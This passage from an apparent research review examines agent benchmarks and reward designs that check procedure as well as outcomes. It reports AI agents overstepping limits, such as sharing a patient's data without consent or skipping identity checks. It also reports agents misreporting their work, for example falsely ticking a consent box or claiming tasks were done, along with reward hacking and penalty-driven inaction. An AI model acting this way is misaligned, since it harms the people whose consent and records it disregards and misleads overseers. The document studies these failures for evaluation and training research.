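| Model | Retail: outcome | Retail: outcome and procedure | Airline: outcome | Airline: outcome and procedure |
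|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on outcomes alone but scored lower when procedure also counted.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that the judge found in the airline tasks and confirmed 124, so the judge had few false positives there. This check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The rates also cover much more than skipped steps. Nearly half of Kimi's airline violations were incorrect statements about policy, and a single such statement disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

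A test of the final database can also penalise good work. In another case, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent correctly refused and offered a new booking, which the policy did allow. She accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the simulation, so the agent never made the booking. The agent earned full marks because the database hadn't changed. If it had made the booking, it would have earned zero.

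In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) automated more of the checking with a tool called AgentPex. It uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's written instructions, then makes further calls to the model to check the record of each run for violations. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than today's.

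Most of the violations AgentPex found in that model's runs were minor. In 449 of the 723, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, and AgentPex flagged its remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step in a plan that AgentPex itself had written. Other violations were serious. The model o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which the other two models never did.

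### Getting a patient a walker

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents as patient advocates, who help people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones, with identifying details removed. Expert advocates specified the required outcomes and the prohibited actions. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent has to find out who will pay for a new one, get a prescription and arrange delivery. It also needs her separate consent to contact her clinic, her insurer, the repair shop and a delivery charity.

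No language model grades the runs. A program keeps track of the facts and checks each action when the agent takes it. To pass strictly, a run must meet four conditions:

- It reaches every required outcome.
- The agent has permission for each protected action.
- Every fact that the agent uses comes from a source it has already confirmed.
- The agent takes no prohibited action.

Another program first confirmed that each case has a route that meets all four, so the agent never has to break a rule to succeed. A language model translates the agent's messages into operations for the program, but Vasudevan and colleagues didn't measure how accurately it did so in the graded runs.

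They ran 14 models three times on every case, for 1,974 runs. The agents reached every outcome in 921 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke at least one rule. Of these, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 used a fact without proper evidence and 88 included a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one kind of violation. Across all the runs, 82% of the permission failures involved the patient's consent, most often because the agent exchanged the patient's information without it.

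The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on light cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. Part of this rise occurs because Vasudevan and colleagues' difficulty score counts the permissions that the agent lacks at the start, so harder cases tend to contain more rules to break. In seven hard cases, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs and broke a rule in all 52, usually by missing the same permission. Without those seven cases, the share for hard cases would be about 34%.

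One of the seven cases involves a man who wants a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for his permission to contact his primary care office and received it. The consent form also had a box to confirm that he had reviewed when the permission ends and how to revoke it, and the agent ticked it without asking him. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said that his consent covered the visit, although it covered only the primary care office. All 16 runs that reached every outcome in this case included the same false statement on the consent form.

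The table shows the seven models that reached every outcome most often. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reached every outcome | Also followed every rule | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 | 52.5 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0 | 52.5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4 | 48.9 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7 | 36.9 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3 | 49.6 | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.6 | 32.6 | 40 |
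| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9 | 46.1 | 14 |

Claude Opus 5 led by almost 16 percentage points on outcomes alone but tied for first on the strict score, which also requires following the rules. Kimi K3 fell from fourth to joint seventh, and GLM-5.2 from sixth to ninth. With only 47 cases, the differences among the six best strict scores could be due to chance.

The agents seem to have broken rules more because they didn't know the procedure than to save effort. When the same model had both a valid and an invalid success on the same case, the invalid run took six more steps on average. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, including the consents to obtain, and the strict pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. General advice helped much less. Agents could open a guide to consent, and within each model,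 29% of the runs that opened it still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of those that didn't.

The agents' claims of completion were also unreliable. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had missed a required outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success, which an outcome test alone can detect.

There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how often professional advocates would break the same rules.

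### Whether the reward caused the violations

These three studies tested finished models without varying how they were trained, so they don't show that a late-only reward caused the violations. A model may also break a rule because it missed the rule or failed to retain it over a long conversation. To find out what a reward does, researchers have to train a model on it and compare its behaviour before and after.

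*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two tasks. In one, the reward depended on how much verified work the agent completed, and the agent could complete more by using unauthorized resources. Training increased both the real work and the violations that raised the reward. In the other, the reward depended on reports about a repair. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repair got worse.

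A reward can therefore cause violations that increase it. This evidence is weaker for violations that leave the reward unchanged, such as skipping a request for consent. In those cases, the reward may simply fail to correct a habit the model already has.

### Penalising the route

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, try to correct such habits by penalising violations and rewarding the outcome. They argue that programs can detect bad moves better than progress. For example, a program can easily check whether an agent phoned someone outside business hours, but not whether the call is going well.

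Penalties can also provide a signal when the outcome reward doesn't. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group settle a billing dispute, but three skip the bank's identity check. The outcome rewards are equal, but a penalty for skipping the check separates those three from the other five. The same is true if all eight attempts fail.

In Li and Shi's method, a program checks each action against the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies to the text of that action rather than to the whole attempt. An action that fulfils a requirement receives a credit in the same way. The method scales the penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't overwhelm them. Li and Shi also add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows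 the rules.

The first tests of the method used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the full method also had a high success rate, and nearly all their attempts followed the rules. Without the credits and demonstrations, the results were unreliable.

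Li and Shi then trained a four-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, with penalties for destructive commands such as deleting a database. It averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for outcome-only training. It also issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of four, so inactivity doesn't explain the drop in violations. However, both versions rarely solved a task (9.7% with penalties and 12.2% without), and Li and Shi acknowledge that they still have to test the method on a model that often succeeds.

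### Agents that learn to do nothing

An agent can avoid every penalty by not acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for each failed step and no reward for success, and its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. When they added a credit for progress, one of three runs recovered completely and the other two still collapsed.

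An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, but it may not be enough while success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, earning one point each time, and loses an average of 0.1 points per attempt in penalties. Acting then earns −0.05 points on average, which is less than the zero points it would earn by doing nothing.

Li and Shi ran into the problem again on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench. When they began with general rules, such as confirming before making certain tool calls, the agent soon stopped making the calls it needed to complete the tasks. Rules taken from the airline's own procedure, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. So did rules about which changes were valid, such as never modifying a basic-economy ticket.

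These better rules still didn't beat outcome-only training. Over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcome-only training and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules about valid changes. An agent already has to look up a reservation to change it correctly, so it learns that step from the outcome reward anyway. The remaining difficulty is working out which of the permitted changes the customer wants, and a rule that specified this would effectively give the agent the answer. The comparison measured only task reward, so the rules may still have reduced violations.

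The first result doesn't fit easily with Li and Shi's main claim that penalties can teach rules that don't affect the outcome. They attribute the collapse to the general rules being unrelated to the reward, but the same could be said of a ban on calls outside business hours. The low starting reward of about 0.09 may have contributed, because an agent that gave up early in training lost little reward.

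Li and Shi also tried using the model itself to detect violations. On customer-service tasks, it found every violation that the program found, and only about 6% of its reports were false alarms. Yet training with the model as the detector left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for the program. They attribute the difference to the false alarms. Process reward models in mathematics can also judge accurately but work poorly as rewards.

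### Records that have to stay unchanged

In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent that keeps a student's files, reminders and a profile of what the student has mastered. In one test before training, the student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The agent wrote an accurate handout and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile although the student hadn't done any work. The teaching content was good enough in 169 of 180 test runs, but 77 of those failed because of what the agent did to the records or the order in which it worked.

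The reward for a run is

(1 − *C*) × (0.35 × *T* + 0.35 × *P* + 0.30 × *J*)

*T* is the share of required changes that the agent made. *P* is the share of rules about order and process that it followed, such as saving a study plan only after asking how much time the student has. *J* is a language model's rating of the saved work. *C* is 1 if the agent made any serious unauthorised change, such as editing a protected file or recording the same exercise twice, and 0 otherwise. A program takes a snapshot of the records before and after every tool call, so an unauthorised change counts even if the agent later reverses it.

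The formula penalizes skipped prerequisites much less than damaged records. In a task with four rules about order, an agent that breaks one and does everything else perfectly earns 0.91, but an agent that edits a protected file earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, without demonstrations. They then tested it three times on each of 60 separately written tasks. The table shows some of the results, counting only runs with good content and no procedural failure.

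| Type of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a topic | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reuse existing exercises | 3 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Ask for missing details, then plan | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Diagnose a student's mistake | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Update preferences | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Schedule reminders | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 11 types, weighted | 51.5% | 80.7% |

The quality of the teaching content stayed the same, so nearly all the improvement came from better handling of the records. The number of runs that failed a required check on the records fell from 63 to 1, and the number with unwanted side effects fell from 84 to 18.

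The agent improved most on tasks where it mainly had to leave records alone or ask a question first. It didn't improve at diagnosis, where it had to read the student's history and decide which records to update. The small declines in updating preferences and scheduling may be a mild form of the inaction trap, though each is based on only six runs.

Wang and colleagues trained only the complete method, so the results don't show how much the all-or-nothing condition contributed. The training and test tasks also cover the same 11 types, so the improvement would probably be smaller on unfamiliar types.

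### Reward, penalty or condition

An agent that is penalised for a violation can still score higher by committing it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts when it asks for consent and in 80% when it doesn't. With one point for success and a penalty of 0.2 for not asking, skipping the request earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.5, so training favours the violation. The penalty has to exceed 0.3 to reverse this, and the designer rarely knows that number in advance. If consent is a condition for any reward, skipping the request earns nothing, even if it raises the success rate.

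A condition therefore suits rules that no success can justify breaking, such as those that protect medical records. The designer can also apply the condition when selecting training examples. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) keeps only successful runs without violations and trains the model to imitate them. Either way, the check must be reliable, because one false alarm cancels all the credit for a good run.

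The agent also has to follow the rule often enough to earn some reward. Before training, the tutoring agent caused no unwanted side effects in just over half of its runs, so most groups of eight runs would have included some that met the condition. On nine of the hard patient-advocacy cases, none of the 378 runs reached every outcome without breaking a rule. A strict condition would have given them all zero reward, while a penalty for each violation would have distinguished a run with one violation from a run with five.

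Rewarding compliance makes sense for a required step that the agent seldom takes, because the agent can't earn the reward by doing nothing. But the agent may then repeat the step just to collect the reward. Li and Shi gave credit for running tests and editing code to a model that was too weak to fix the bugs it was given. The model ended up running tests about eight times per attempt in one training run and about 13 times in another, but still fixed almost nothing.

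One precaution is to make credit depend on earlier choices, as the progress score for command-line agents did. *MATCH* (2026) gives no credit for the details of a tool call if the agent chose the wrong tool. Another precaution is to keep a separate reward for the result. *AgentLTL* (2026) rewards agents for making the required tool calls in the required order as well as for correct answers, and both improved together during training.

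Sometimes the designer can build the rule into the software, for example by making a booking system refuse any change until the agent has checked the caller's identity. The check becomes an ordinary prerequisite, like the pickaxe a Minecraft player needs to mine a diamond, but the agent still has to discover it. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent could change a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The model never read the list, even when its instructions stated the rule, so rewards had nothing to reinforce, and every method that relied on them alone failed. After a single demonstration, the model learned to complete the task every time, including on test versions it hadn't seen.
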